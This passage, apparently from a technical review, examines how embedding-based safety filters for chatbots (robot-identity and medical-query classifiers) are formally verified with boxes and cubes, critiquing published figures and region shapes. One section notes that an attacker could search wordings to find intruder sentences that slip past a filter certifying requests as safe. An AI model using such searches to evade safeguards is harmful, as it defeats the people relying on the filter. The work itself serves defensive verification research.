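Some of the other figures on the filter look unreliable. With all three encoders, it keeps 99% of the word edits to positive robot sentences but only about 12.5% of those to negative ones. The same edits are unlikely to change the meaning of one class so much more than the other, so the perturbations were probably mismatched with their originals. Casadio and colleagues also measure overlap with ROUGE-N, which counts the words or runs of N words that two texts share, and suggest that the results show the filter removing rewordings with invented content. But before filtering, the robot rewordings score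 0.500 for single words and 0.557 for pairs of adjacent words. The score for pairs should not be higher, because a pair can match only if both its words match.

### Rewordings from newer models

Vicuna-13B is an old model, and its prompt didn't tell it to preserve the meaning. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) used newer models and also asked for five paraphrases at a time, but its prompt required them to preserve the meaning, avoid negations, keep questions as questions and complete any fragments. The last instruction would help with medical titles such as "Hair loss!", which Vicuna turned into mock-archaic lines like "Baldness is upon thee!".

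The choice of model also matters a great deal. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, gave several models the same instructions for rewording factual questions and measured how often the meaning survived and how much the rewordings of each question differed.

| Model | Meaning preserved | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 98.7% | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.4% | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 96.0% | 0.89 |
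| Hallucination-R1-3B | 87.5% | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.7% | 0.90 |

Qwen3-8B has the best score for meaning mainly because it tends to produce near-copies. Boxes built from those would be small, clean regions that miss most of what users write. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B produce paraphrases that are both varied and accurate, but DeepSeek-V3 also judged the meaning of every model's paraphrases, including its own. People accepted 83% of a sample from Hallucination-R1, a small model that Yu and colleagues trained to write difficult paraphrases, while DeepSeek-V3 accepted 87.5% of the full set.

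Other studies confirm that the choice of judge affects the result. In *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026), two models judged the same 250 paraphrases written by Claude. GPT-4.1 found 6 failures and Gemini 2.0 Flash found 20. *SPARTA* (2025) reports that model judges often accept paraphrases so long or abstract that they resemble riddles. Its remedies include using a stricter prompt, keeping only paraphrases that receive the judge's top score, and filtering out semantically distant sentences.

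Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, describes a better way to build a paraphrase set. Claude Opus 4.6 reworded 300 English sentences, a separate encoder filtered them with a cosine threshold of 0.80, and native speakers then checked meaning and naturalness. They accepted 96.0% of the English rewordings unchanged. Because the filtering encoder was not the model under study, a fault in the model under study could not directly determine which sentences passed. But the sentences came from news, children's and travel texts, which are tidier than chatbot questions. Acceptance was also lower in other languages, where Claude had translated the English rewordings, at 90.7% in Russian and 70.7% in Serbian.

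Even if 96% of rewordings are valid and errors are independent, 18% of boxes with five rewordings each would contain a faulty one. Getting that share down to 5% would require 99% of rewordings to be valid. No automatic judge in these studies has shown that accuracy on short chatbot questions, so people still have to read some of the sentences. To decide which to read first, an engineer can remove each rewording from its box in turn, measure how much the box narrows, and start with the sentences that stretch it most. A rewording that stretches the box a lot may still be valid, so throwing it out unread would repeat the mistake of the cosine filter.

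## Checking whether any size separates paraphrases from other sentences

A region has to contain the listed paraphrases and exclude sentences of other classes, but for some sentences no size does both. An engineer can test for this before training a classifier or running a verifier, because the test needs only the encoder and two lists of sentences.

### The test for a ball

Let x be the embedding of the original sentence. One list holds its paraphrases, and the other holds edits that change its meaning. Write p for the distance from x to the farthest paraphrase and q for the distance from x to the nearest edit. A ball of radius r around x contains every paraphrase when r ≥ p and leaves out every edit when r < q. Some radius does both exactly when

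p < q.

If the gap, q − p, is positive, every radius from p up to but not including q works. Otherwise, no radius works. This holds for any measure of distance, including the largest difference in any one coordinate, which defines an ε-cube.

The table applies the test to two invented sentences, using that cube distance. The first row uses the valid variants of "Are you a robot?" from the earlier example.

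| Original | Farthest paraphrase | Nearest edit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you a robot?" (2, 2) | "Would you be a robot?" (3.1, 2.7), distance 1.1 | "Are you a doctor?" (5.2, 3.0), distance 3.2 | 2.1 |
| "Tell me if you are a robot" (4, 3) | "Is this a machine I'm talking to?" (4.6, 5.2), distance 2.2 | "Don't tell me if you are a robot" (5, 3.1), distance 1.0 | −1.2 |

"Are you a robot?" passes because a cube with ε = 2 separates its paraphrases from other sentences. This cube is also small enough for a proof, since the invented filter gives the same answer throughout the cube for any ε below 3. "Tell me if you are a robot" fails. Its negation shares nearly all its words and is less than half as far away as the paraphrase, so any cube that contains the paraphrase also contains the negation.

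When the gap is negative and the nearest edit belongs to another class, every cube either leaves out a listed paraphrase or contains that edit. If the cube contains the edit and the classifier gets it right, the proof fails. If the classifier gets it wrong, a successful proof would certify a mistake. A better verifier or more training of the classifier can't help, because the distances depend only on the encoder.

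Adding a sentence to either list can shrink the gap but never widen it. A positive gap could therefore disappear if someone finds a more distant paraphrase or a closer edit. Once the gap is negative, it stays negative for that encoder unless a sentence was put on the wrong list.

### Why a box can pass where a cube fails

Any box that contains a sentence and its paraphrases also contains the smallest such box. So some box separates the two lists exactly when the smallest one contains no edit.

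For "Tell me if you are a robot", the smallest box runs from 4 to 4.6 in the first number and from 3 to 5.2 in the second. The negation has a first number of 5, so it falls outside the box. The cube must extend 2.2 in every direction because the paraphrase is that far away in the second number, but the box extends that far only in the second number. The box is also provable because its largest sum is 9.8, which is under the filter's limit of 10, while the cube's largest sum is 11.4.

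The smallest box always fits inside the cube with ε = p, so a box passes wherever a cube does. But a box can fail where a round ball, which uses straight-line distance, passes. With the original at (0, 0), paraphrases at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an edit at (0.9, 0.9), the ball of radius 1 excludes the edit but the box contains it. If the encoder had put the negation at (4.5, 3.2), no box could have separated it from the paraphrase.

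*Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) uses a related idea to help encoders handle negation. It multiplies each coordinate by its own weight before comparing sentences, which in effect makes the ball narrower in some directions than in others.

### Separating classes rather than meanings

To certify a classifier, the region around a sentence needs to exclude only sentences that belong to other classes. The region around "Are you a robot?" can include "Are you a chatbot?", which means something different but should get the same result from the filter. It must exclude "Are you a doctor?" Edits that change the class are a subset of those that change the meaning, so the nearest class-changing edit is at least as far from the original sentence as the nearest meaning-changing one.

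This helps more with medical queries, which usually stay medical when edited, than with identity questions, which are a narrower class. Sentences of another class don't have to be edits of the original, so the list should include any that the encoder places nearby.

### How often the gap is positive

Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, measured the gap between meanings on real text. The paper is a single-author preprint from a company, Ascendr, Inc., and it promotes a certificate system that includes this test. But the result on short queries is easier to believe because it went against the system and Koomullil had registered the pass marks in advance.

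The short texts were 209 questions, most of them 10 to 20 tokens long, from the question-answering dataset HotpotQA. Tokens are the words and word pieces a model reads. For each question, GPT-5 wrote 25 paraphrases and 15 edits that changed its meaning, and three other language models checked them. Koomullil compared straight-line distances under two encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and the open model all-mpnet-base-v2 (MPNet). He repeated the test on 64 paragraphs from the same dataset, whose median length was about 110 tokens.

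| Text | Encoder | Gap positive | 95% interval | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 209 short questions | text-embedding-3-large | 29.7% | 23.4% to 35.9% | 80% |
| 209 short questions | MPNet | 19.6% | 14.4% to 24.9% | 60% |
| 64 paragraphs | text-embedding-3-large | 100% | 94.4% to 100% | 70% |
| 64 paragraphs | MPNet | 98.4% | 91.6% to 100% | 55% |

For at least seven in ten of the short questions, no ball could hold all 25 paraphrases and exclude all 15 edits. The three checking models agreed closely, but Koomullil reports no human check, so some of the failures may come from mislabeled variants.

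The result depends strongly on the kinds of paraphrase and edit. This breakdown is for text-embedding-3-large on the short questions. Koomullil did it after seeing the main result and calls it exploratory. A dash means he gives no figure.

| Paraphrases made by | Against swapped names | Against negations | Against one changed attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacing, capitals or punctuation | 96.7% | 86.5% | – |
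| Synonyms | 91.3% | 83.6% | – |
| Reordering | 86.1% | – | 45.5% |
| Full rewording | 84.7% | – | 45.0% |

Edits that change a single attribute, such as a date or number, are the hardest to separate from paraphrases. Even when the only paraphrases are changes to spacing, capitals or punctuation, the gap against all the edits is positive for just 64% of questions. In the other 36%, a cosmetic change moved the embedding at least as far as some change of meaning did.

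The paragraph result looks much better, but the two tests may not be comparable. Koomullil reports the gap as a difference of squared distances, with a median of 0.39 for paragraphs under text-embedding-3-large. For half of the paragraphs, then, the nearest edit is at a squared distance of at least 0.39, which means a cosine similarity of about 0.8 or less. When full rewordings are compared with edits that change a single attribute, the median gap is 0.465, which means a similarity of at most 0.77. Changing one date in a paragraph of 110 tokens should not move its embedding that far, so the paragraph edits may have altered much more text than the question edits did.

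Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026) add to this doubt in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*. They insert "not" or an article such as "the" into a sentence and compare how far each insertion moves the embedding. They note that changing one word can matter less in a twenty-word sentence than in a five-word one, and they list sentence length among the causes of failure. If they are right, paraphrases should be harder to separate from other sentences in longer texts when the size of the edit stays the same.

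Questions to a chatbot resemble Koomullil's short questions, so the lower figures are the relevant ones. They don't carry over directly, because he tested whether balls in the encoders' full space separate different meanings, while the classifier of Casadio and colleagues requires cubes or boxes in 30 dimensions that separate classes.

### How encoders place negations, swaps and reordered words

Koomullil attributes the results on short questions to encoders placing short texts mainly by their wording. A negation keeps almost every word, while a good paraphrase may replace most of them. Frias (2026) tested this explanation on 20 short instructions with nine encoder configurations in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, another small preprint by one author.

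People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two. In Frias's material, such reversals had a word overlap of about 0.72 with the original, on a scale from 0 to 1, while full restatements had 0.06. The reversal's embedding was closer to the original's than the restatement's was in all 180 comparisons. When Frias matched the word overlap of reversals and restatements, the reversal was farther from the original in 29 of 36 comparisons. Reversing the meaning does move the embedding, but a large change of wording usually moves it farther.

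One of Frias's examples changes only "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" in an instruction, and the two versions have a cosine similarity of 0.96. Frias audited a checking tool that raises an alarm when similarity falls below 0.6, the threshold Casadio and colleagues used to filter perturbations. The tool missed all 56 meaning-breaking changes.

Other studies disagree about which edits are hardest to detect. *Sentence Smith* (2025) reports that negations fooled encoders in 29% of cases and role swaps ("the nurse called the doctor" for "the doctor called the nurse") in 21%. In *ALEE* (2026), explicit negation was consistently the easiest edit to detect, while role swaps and antonyms were harder. *The Sound of Absence* (2026), which tests encoders that match text to audio, found that a query's negation lay at least as close to it as its paraphrase did, and that swapping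 the content moved the query much farther. The result for swapped content fits Koomullil's finding that swapped names are the easiest edits to keep out. But negation's rank varies so much that an engineer has to measure it on the encoder in use.

How encoders rank against each other also depends on the material. *Do General NLP Embeddings Capture Ontological Reasoning?* (2026) tests statements about how categories relate, and counts how often an encoder places a sentence nearer to its match than to a false alternative. Text-embedding-3-large did so in only 39% of cases, though it had beaten MPNet on Koomullil's short questions. MPNet and a small MiniLM model, the type of encoder Casadio and colleagues used for most of their results, generally scored between 63% and 66%. Even these scores overstate how well the encoders would separate paraphrases from other sentences, because comparing one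 match with one alternative is easier than requiring the farthest of many paraphrases to lie nearer than the closest edit.

Negation can also narrow the gap between paraphrases and other sentences by moving valid paraphrases farther from the original. *PSF-Med* (2026) used a clinical encoder to measure the distance between medical questions and their rewordings. The mean distance was 0.274 for rewordings that used negation without changing the meaning, and 0.237 for those that replaced words with synonyms. A region for medical queries may therefore need to be wider to hold valid paraphrases that contain "not" or "no".

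### The intruders that Casadio and colleagues found

Casadio and colleagues did not measure the gap. They built a box around each positive sentence and its variants, made perturbations of negative sentences in the same way, and counted how many fell inside a box. The highest counts were:

| Dataset | Boxes with an intruder | Negative perturbations inside a box |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 3 of 3,400 (0.09%) | 101 of 40,270 (0.25%) |
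| Medical | 0 of 989 | 0 of 12,709 |

One intruder is "You a chump", which the perturbation program made by deleting the first word of the negative sentence "Are you a chump?" The encoder placed it inside a proved box for identity questions, so the filter would respond to the insult by stating that it is a machine.

Casadio and colleagues suggest that some errors come from the labels. The negative training data include "are robot you you a", which is labelled negative because it is ungrammatical. But their program turns "Are you a robot?" into very similar strings and counts them as positive, and no encoder could be expected to separate the two groups. "You a chump" is different, since nobody would read it as a question about being a machine.

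The share of boxes that contain intruders can also be low even when there are many intruders, as the two robot figures show. All 101 intruders lie in three boxes, an average of about 34 each. With another version of the classifier, a single box held 72.

### How much the low counts show

The percentages for boxes are too low, because the counts cover only proved boxes while the divisor includes all of them. The baseline, which had ordinary but not robust training, and one of the robustly trained classifiers use identical boxes, yet the number of negative perturbations inside is 27 for the baseline and 72 for the other. The numbers could not differ if every box counted. With the classifier behind the figure of 3, the verifier proved 21.89% of the boxes, or about 744 of 3,400. Three in 744 is 0.4%, more than four times the published rate. For the baseline it is one in about 87. (If the true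 number of boxes is 2,890, as seems likely, both rates are slightly higher.)

Counting negatives only in proved boxes also removes most of the evidence about the encoder. If a box contains a negative that the classifier correctly rejects, the proof fails and the box isn't counted. The negative perturbations derive from training sentences, most of which the classifier has learned to reject. A low count of negatives in proved boxes may therefore mean that the classifier is accurate and the proof has excluded the boxes with negatives in them, even if the encoder places many negatives among the positives. This is reassuring for someone who relies only on proved boxes, but it doesn't show that paraphrases and other sentences are separable. A count over all the boxes would test that, but Casadio and colleagues don't give one.

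The boxes are also small, and enlarging them to reach human rewordings can only add intruders.

None of the 12,709 negative sentences in the medical data fell inside a proved box, but the true rate could still be above zero. If a fraction f of negative sentences fell inside proved boxes, the chance of finding none in n independent draws would be (1 − f)ⁿ. With n = 12,709, this chance is 5% at f ≈ 0.024%, so independent draws would rule out higher rates at 95% confidence. These draws are not independent, because they include 5,260 character edits at five per sentence, which implies only 1,052 original sentences. If all variants of a sentence tend to fall on the same side of a boundary, n is closer to 1,052 and the bound rises to about 0.28%.

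Both bounds apply only to sentences from the same source, randomly chosen parts of Reddit, and few of those are likely to be near misses. The intruders turned up in the robot dataset, whose negatives include many that Gros and colleagues wrote to be confusing.

Such a bound doesn't cover intruders that someone searches for deliberately. A person who can query the filter may try hundreds of wordings and keep one that works, and even a rate of 0.024% leaves many intruders to find. An engineer can run the same search first by swapping the nouns, names, roles and numbers in each proved box's sentences, then encoding every result that no longer belongs to the class to check whether it still falls inside the box.

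### What an intruder costs

A proof shows that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the region, so it must misclassify any sentence there that needs a different answer. Retraining the classifier to get that sentence right would make the proof fail, so the engineer has to change the region or the encoder.

How serious the mistake is depends on what the filter does with the certified class. Casadio and colleagues certify only the class that the filter should catch, such as identity questions or medical queries. Inside a proved region, the filter can't miss such a query, and a sentence of another kind only triggers an unnecessary disclosure or refusal. Most of these unnecessary responses will come from outside the proved regions anyway. On the robot test set, about 15% of the sentences that the robustly trained filter flags are not identity questions.

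A rate of 0.25% might be acceptable in a filter that blocks requests, but in a filter that lets through requests certified as safe, it gives an attacker a reliable way past it, because the proved answer never varies. The second kind of filter therefore needs smaller regions and a much more thorough search for intruders.

### Shrinking a box to remove an intruder

Casadio and colleagues remove known negatives from their largest boxes by moving one face inward past the unwanted sentence. Doing this to a paraphrase box always excludes at least one of the sentences it was built from, because the box is the smallest that holds them and so every face touches at least one.

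Region B from the first example is a box from 5 to 6 and from 2 to 3.5, drawn around "Am I speaking with a person?" at (5, 2) and perturbations at (6, 2.4) and (5.6, 3.5). It also contains "Are you a doctor?" at (5.2, 3.0), which the engineer can exclude by moving one face of the box inward. Moving the left face would also exclude the original sentence, and moving the top face would exclude the perturbation at (5.6, 3.5). Moving either of the other faces would exclude two of the three sentences. The engineer would presumably move the top face, which removes a third of the box to exclude a single point. Any unwritten paraphrases in that third would no longer be certified either.

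Shrinking the region only means that no certificate now covers the error on "Are you a doctor?" The question still has a sum of 8.2, so the filter still misclassifies it as an identity question.

When few regions have intruders, the engineer can delete those regions. Deleting three proved boxes out of 744 would remove all 101 known intruders in the robot set. The engineer can also split a box. In region B, one box could hold the sentences at (5, 2) and (6, 2.4), and a small cube could surround (5.6, 3.5). This keeps all three listed sentences and leaves out the doctor question. But the new box reaches only 2.4 in the second number, so it leaves out "Am I texting a real human?" at (5.4, 2.6), a test paraphrase that the box with the lowered top would have kept.

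## Setting the shape and size of the region

Once an engineer has a list of valid paraphrases and knows which sentences to keep out, they must decide how far the region should extend in each direction. The simplest rule is to use the same radius, ε, for every sentence. The engineer draws a cube of that size around each embedding and runs the verifier, as Casadio and colleagues did with ε = 0.005 and ε = 0.05.

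A single radius works poorly because the limits on a cube's size vary from sentence to sentence. Each cube has to reach its sentence's farthest listed paraphrase, but its radius must stay below the breaking point, where the proof starts to fail. The table gives both distances for four sentences under the invented filter, which labels a sentence an identity question when the two numbers in its embedding add up to less than 10.

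| Sentence | Radius that reaches all its paraphrases | Breaking point |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you a robot?" (2, 2) | 1.1 | 3 |
| "Am I speaking with a person?" (5, 2) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| "Aren't you a chatbot?" (2, 5) | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| "Tell me if you are a robot" (4, 3) | 2.2 | 1.5 |

A radius of 1.1 includes all the paraphrases of "Are you a robot?" but leaves out at least one paraphrase of each of the other three sentences. Raising the radius to 1.5 makes the proofs for those three fail. Choosing a separate radius for each sentence wouldn't help, because each of the three needs a radius at least as large as the one at which its proof fails. Using paraphrase boxes instead makes the proofs succeed for two of them, "Am I speaking with a person?" and "Tell me if you are a robot".

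### The largest radius the verifier can prove

The engineer can search for the largest cube that the verifier can prove around each sentence, instead of fixing ε in advance. The engineer tries a larger cube after each pass and a smaller one after each failure. Halving the search interval each time finds a radius between 0 and 0.05 to within 0.001 in six runs per sentence, or about 17,000 runs for the 2,890 robot sentences. The exact radius beyond which the property fails is called the maximal safe radius. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (2020) applied the idea to classifiers that read word vectors, including GloVe, a widely used pre-trained set.

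For a given classifier and set of central sentences, using each sentence's largest provable cube maximizes certified coverage, because that cube contains all the sentence's smaller ones. If ε is instead fixed at 0.05, a sentence whose breaking point is 0.04 counts as a failure and adds no coverage.

However, this radius depends on the classifier, not on how far paraphrases lie from the sentence. A useless filter that treats every input as an identity question would have an unlimited radius everywhere. With the invented filter, a cube with ε = 1.4 around "Am I speaking with a person?" passes even though it contains "Are you a doctor?", which is 1.0 away, and leaves out one of the sentence's own paraphrases, which is 1.5 away.

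The rule also makes the verification rate uninformative, because nearly every correctly classified sentence has some provable cube, however small, so the rate would be close to the classifier's accuracy. An engineer using this rule should look at the radii instead, and search each cube for intruders before accepting it.

### Building a paraphrase box

A paraphrase box is the smallest box that contains the embeddings of a sentence and its perturbations, so these sentences determine its size. Casadio and colleagues embed the sentences, rotate the vectors so that the coordinate axes follow the directions in which the data extend farthest, and then take the smallest and largest value in each coordinate.

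The rotation uses singular value decomposition, which factors a matrix into two rotations and a set of stretches. With one embedding in each row of a matrix X, the decomposition is X = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular directions, ordered by how far the data extend along them, and XV gives the data's coordinates along those directions. (The decomposition measures extent from the origin, so an engineer who wants the directions of greatest spread should first subtract the mean.)

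If four embeddings are at (0, 0), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (4, 4), the smallest box with sides along the original axes is 4 by 4, with an area of 16. The points lie roughly along a diagonal, so after the rotation they extend 5.66 in one direction and 1.41 in the other, and the new box has an area of 8. The rotation doesn't change the distances between the points, and the area it saves comes from empty corners.

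Casadio and colleagues align the axes with the sentences of a whole class, but the variants of one sentence may extend in other directions. A separate rotation for each sentence would fit its variants better, and an ordinary verifier could still handle it. If A is the sentence's rotation and z = Au, the engineer can replace the classifier's first-layer weights W with WA, which keeps the network the same size, and verify the new network over an ordinary box in u. Casadio and colleagues report no test of per-sentence rotation.

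### How many new paraphrases a small sample can capture

The box contains every paraphrase in the sample, but a certificate is useful for paraphrases outside the sample. A rough calculation shows why a box built from a few paraphrases may contain few others.

Suppose k sentences determine the box and a new paraphrase comes from the same source. In any coordinate, each of the k + 1 values is equally likely to be the smallest or the largest, so the new one lies outside the box's range with probability 2/(k + 1). With seven sentences, that is 25%. If the 30 coordinates were independent, the new paraphrase would be inside the box with probability 0.75³⁰, or about 0.02%. With 17 sentences, this probability would be about 3%, and an even chance would require 87 sentences.

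Real coordinates aren't independent, and measured coverage is much higher than this, partly because the test variants come from the same editing program as the sample and can land in a neighbouring sentence's box. But a box fitted to a small sample still tends to be too small, because a variant is outside if it falls out of range in even one coordinate, and a small sample rarely reaches the extremes in all 30.

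A tighter shape than a box would contain even fewer unseen paraphrases. The convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains all the sentences, has none of the box's empty corners. Casadio and colleagues consider it the ideal shape but reject it because constructing it takes too much computation. The work grows as p^(m/2) for p points in m dimensions, which is about 3 × 10¹⁸ for 17 points in 30 dimensions. A more basic problem is that the hull of 17 points in 30 dimensions is flat. It extends in at most 16 directions and has zero volume, so a new paraphrase would almost never fall inside it. Most of the unseen paraphrases in a box would therefore have to lie in its empty corners, which also make the box hard to verify.

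Zonotopes, shapes built by adding line segments together, lie between the two. On the medical data, with a robustly trained classifier, the verifier CORA proved 55.73% of zonotopes and 29.10% of rotated boxes. Casadio and colleagues don't report how many paraphrases the zonotopes contain, so it isn't clear how much coverage the smaller shape loses.

### Boxes and cubes of similar volume

A paraphrase box could do better than a cube simply because its size is more suitable. To separate size from shape, Casadio and colleagues compared boxes with cubes of ε = 0.05, which have similar average volumes. The table shows the two kinds of box for which they measured coverage, with the baseline classifier. "Side" is again the side of a cube with the same volume as the average region.

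| Regions | Side | ERAN proved | Marabou proved | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot: cubes, ε = 0.05 | 0.100 | 0.00% | 1.79% | 38.47% |
| Robot: word-edit boxes | 0.101 | 1.80% | 11.69% | 47.67% |
| Medical: cubes, ε = 0.05 | 0.100 | 5.00% | 37.96% | 28.49% |
| Medical: Polyjuice boxes | 0.119 | 50.09% | 61.57% | 28.74% |

On the robot data, the boxes contain 13,290 more of the 144,500 test perturbations than the cubes do. The comparison favours the boxes, because the program that made their word edits also made many of the test perturbations. ERAN proved fewer than one in fifty of the boxes, so most of the added coverage has no certificate.

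The medical result is the reverse. The boxes contain only 28 more of the 11,209 test perturbations than the cubes do, but ERAN proved ten times as large a share of the boxes, even though the average Polyjuice box has about 200 times the volume of a cube. In 30 dimensions, that difference in volume makes the sides only 19% longer. The advantage is smaller with Marabou, so some of it came from ERAN's loose bounds on the cubes.

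The other medical boxes suggest that volume predicts poorly whether a region will be verified. Casadio and colleagues built separate boxes from character deletions, insertions, repetitions, replacements and swaps, and another set from all of these together. The largest kind of box (Polyjuice) has about 22,000 times the average volume of the smallest (insertions). Yet ERAN's verification rate is between 37% and 50% for every kind, compared with 5% for the cubes.

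As with the cluster boxes, the likely reason is that a cube also extends in directions where the sentences hardly differ, and the classifier may be sensitive there. The widths of a paraphrase box "may vary greatly" between coordinates, so Casadio and colleagues gave their training method a separate step length for each coordinate.

But average volume doesn't show that shape is the whole explanation. In 30 dimensions, one slightly wider box can have more volume than hundreds of others combined, and a single box with sides of 0.15 would exceed the published total for all the Polyjuice boxes. Most of the Polyjuice boxes could therefore be smaller than the cubes, and the small ones may be the ones that passed. Comparing each box with a cube of the same volume around the same sentence would settle this, but the published figures are only averages.

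The number of Polyjuice boxes is also uncertain. Dividing their total volume by their average volume gives about 811, but the paper lists 989. Polyjuice may have produced no usable variants for the remaining sentences. If so, the boxes matched the cubes' coverage with fewer regions, but the two verification rates are for different sets of sentences.

Of these regions, the boxes are still the better choice in practice. They had higher verification rates and at least as much coverage on both datasets, and neither measure depends on volume.

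### Adding a margin to the box

A box around a small sample is probably too small, so the obvious correction is to move every face outward by a margin δ. The box around "Are you a robot?" and its three valid variants runs from 1.9 to 3.1 in the first dimension and from 1.8 to 2.7 in the second. It contains one of the five test paraphrases. With δ = 0.9, it also reaches "r u an machine" at (1.0, 3.5). The largest sum in the box rises from 5.8 to 7.6, so the proof still succeeds. It would fail at δ = 2.1, where the box also reaches "Are you a doctor?"

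For a box with margin δ to be provable, δ must be smaller than the breaking point of every sentence used to build the box, because the box contains a cube of size δ around each one. Marabou proved only 1.79% of the robot cubes with ε = 0.05, so hardly any robot box could be proved with a margin of 0.05. ERAN proved most robot cubes with ε = 0.005, but cubes of that size contained only 1.95% of the test perturbations. A useful margin for robot questions, if one exists, would have to lie between 0.005 and 0.05.

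A uniform margin also brings back the cube's main fault, because it adds the same width in every direction. The engineer can instead extend each side in proportion to its length. Adding 10% at both ends, for example, makes every side 1.2 times as long and the volume about 237 times as large. If the classifier's margin is a linear function, however, its largest possible drop from the centre of the box grows by only 20%. This version still adds almost nothing in a coordinate where the sample happened not to vary.

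Casadio and colleagues tested neither kind of margin. An engineer could choose a margin by holding back some paraphrases and widening the boxes until they contain, for example, 90% of those paraphrases. Measuring coverage would then require a fresh set, because the held-back paraphrases helped set the size.

### Checking a finite list

The engineer can also skip the region and run the filter on every sentence in a list. This tests the encoder and the classifier together on real text, and for those sentences the result is as certain as a proof. There is no empty space in a region to cause false alarms, and a sentence that doesn't belong is included only if someone lists it. But the result doesn't cover any unlisted sentence, even one that differs from a listed sentence by a single comma.

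For short questions, a list can cover many paraphrases. The grammar behind the R-U-A-Robot dataset produces more than 100,000 strings, which is a manageable number for a small encoder. Typing errors are harder to list because the number of variants grows quickly with each added error. There are at most 442 ways to insert one lower-case letter into "Are you a robot?", about 103,000 ways to insert two and about 17 million ways to insert three. An engineer might list all the single errors and use a region to cover the combinations.

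Even simple changes to a longer text can produce too many versions to list. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, let an attacker replace any words in a film review with similar ones, which gave the median review 10³¹ possible versions. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019), which studied synonyms and character flips, reports that interval bounds take constant time and are exponentially more efficient than checking every version.

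### Boxes around synonyms

The paraphrase box derives from work on word substitutions by Jia and colleagues. They allowed each word up to eight substitutes, which were its nearest neighbours within a maximum distance in a vector space designed to keep antonyms apart. At test time, they also used a language model to exclude substitutes that made the text too improbable. For each word in the review, they then drew the smallest box that contained the vectors of the word and its substitutes.

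If each word's box contains all its substitutes, the boxes together contain all 10³¹ versions of the review, so a single proof over the boxes covers every version. Interval bounds certified 74.2% of 1,000 test reviews for a network trained for the purpose.

Word substitutions give much stronger coverage than a sentence-level box because the engineer defines the full set of rewordings and builds boxes that must contain it. A sentence-level box is built from only a sample of paraphrases, so nothing guarantees that it will contain the next one. However, substitution covers a narrow kind of rewording. It can't add, remove or reorder words, so it never turns "Are you a robot?" into "Am I speaking with a person?"

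The substitutes aren't always good, either. In one example, a reviewer can't wait "till this comes out on DVD", and a search for errors replaced "till" with "unless". The review is still positive, but the new sentence isn't a paraphrase of the original.

Jia and colleagues also found that shape matters even when the list of substitutes stays the same. They passed the GloVe vectors through a learned layer and drew the boxes afterwards, so training tended to arrange each word's substitutes to fit closely in a box. This network certified 72.5% of the development reviews. They could not get above 52.2% without the layer or with the boxes drawn before it. Casadio and colleagues' rotation has a similar purpose, but it is computed from the data alone and doesn't adapt to the classifier.

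Growing a region by joining neighbours together can make it too large, as one experiment in the same paper shows. Jia and colleagues considered giving the same vector to any two words connected by a chain of substitutes, which would make the classifier treat them identically. Of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, 19,122 ended up in a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Each substitution may roughly preserve the meaning, but the small changes add up. An engineer who keeps adding paraphrases of paraphrases to a sentence's region could likewise end up including sentences with a very different meaning.

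Later work looked for shapes that fit the substitutes more closely than a box. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (2021) proposed that a region should include every allowed substitute (inclusiveness), be as small as possible beyond that (exclusiveness), and be convex and continuous so that gradient-based optimisation works well on it. The paper chose the convex hull and used it to train classifiers against attacks. A tight hull is a sensible choice when the list of substitutes is complete, because the region doesn't need to cover any unlisted words. This argument doesn't apply to a handful of sampled sentences. A hull can also contain unwanted words, even though it is the smallest convex set that includes the substitutes.

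*Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) learned the shape from data. It trained a conditional variational autoencoder, a type of generative model, to represent how an input can change, and tested it on images with common kinds of corruption. A version for sentences could learn how rewording moves an embedding. But an engineer would still have to set the region's size by deciding how much of the learned variation to include.

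Another line of work avoided regions in the vector space. *SAFER* (2020) classifies many copies of a text with words randomly substituted, and derives a guarantee from the statistics of the answers. It doesn't need access to the model's internal structure, so it could be applied to BERT, which earlier certification methods could not handle. It reached 87.35% certified accuracy on film reviews. The guarantee has a small probability of error and covers only substitutions from a synonym table. *SAFER* needs no radius for sentences, but someone still has to decide which words count as synonyms. *S-GBT* (2026), a method for certifying against word substitutions, again defines a word's synonyms as its nearest neighbours within a chosen distance.

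### Why a radius doesn't carry over to another encoder

A value such as ε = 0.05 is meaningful only for a particular encoder. Casadio and colleagues report that the paraphrase boxes from their two GPT-based encoders have volumes 52 to 55 orders of magnitude larger than those from Sentence-BERT. If all three sets of embeddings have 30 dimensions, the sides of the boxes are about 54 to 68 times as long. A cube with ε = 0.05 in the Sentence-BERT space would correspond to one with ε of roughly 3 in the GPT-based spaces. An engineer who switched from Sentence-BERT to either GPT-based encoder and kept ε = 0.05 would certify cubes far too small to hold the same paraphrases.

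Marabou proved fewer of the boxes from the GPT-based encoders. With classifiers that had no robust training, it proved 58.71% of the medical boxes for Sentence-BERT, but 11.02% and 13.44% for the two GPT-based encoders. Casadio and colleagues link this to the boxes' larger volumes, but scale alone can't make a region harder to prove. Multiplying every embedding by 60 and dividing the classifier's first-layer weights by 60 leaves every answer and every proof unchanged, but increases each box's volume by a factor of about 10⁵³. The difference must have another cause, such as how the encoders arrange sentences relative to one another, or how well the classifiers trained on larger inputs.

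Sizes are easier to compare once the scale of the embeddings is divided out. For words, Jia and colleagues divided a box's width in each coordinate by that coordinate's standard deviation across the vocabulary, then averaged the results. An engineer can do the same for sentences by expressing ε as a fraction of their typical spread. The same fraction may not suit a new encoder, because changing the encoder can also change which sentences are close together. The engineer therefore has to embed the paraphrases and the sentences to keep out again, and remeasure the distances, before choosing a new size.

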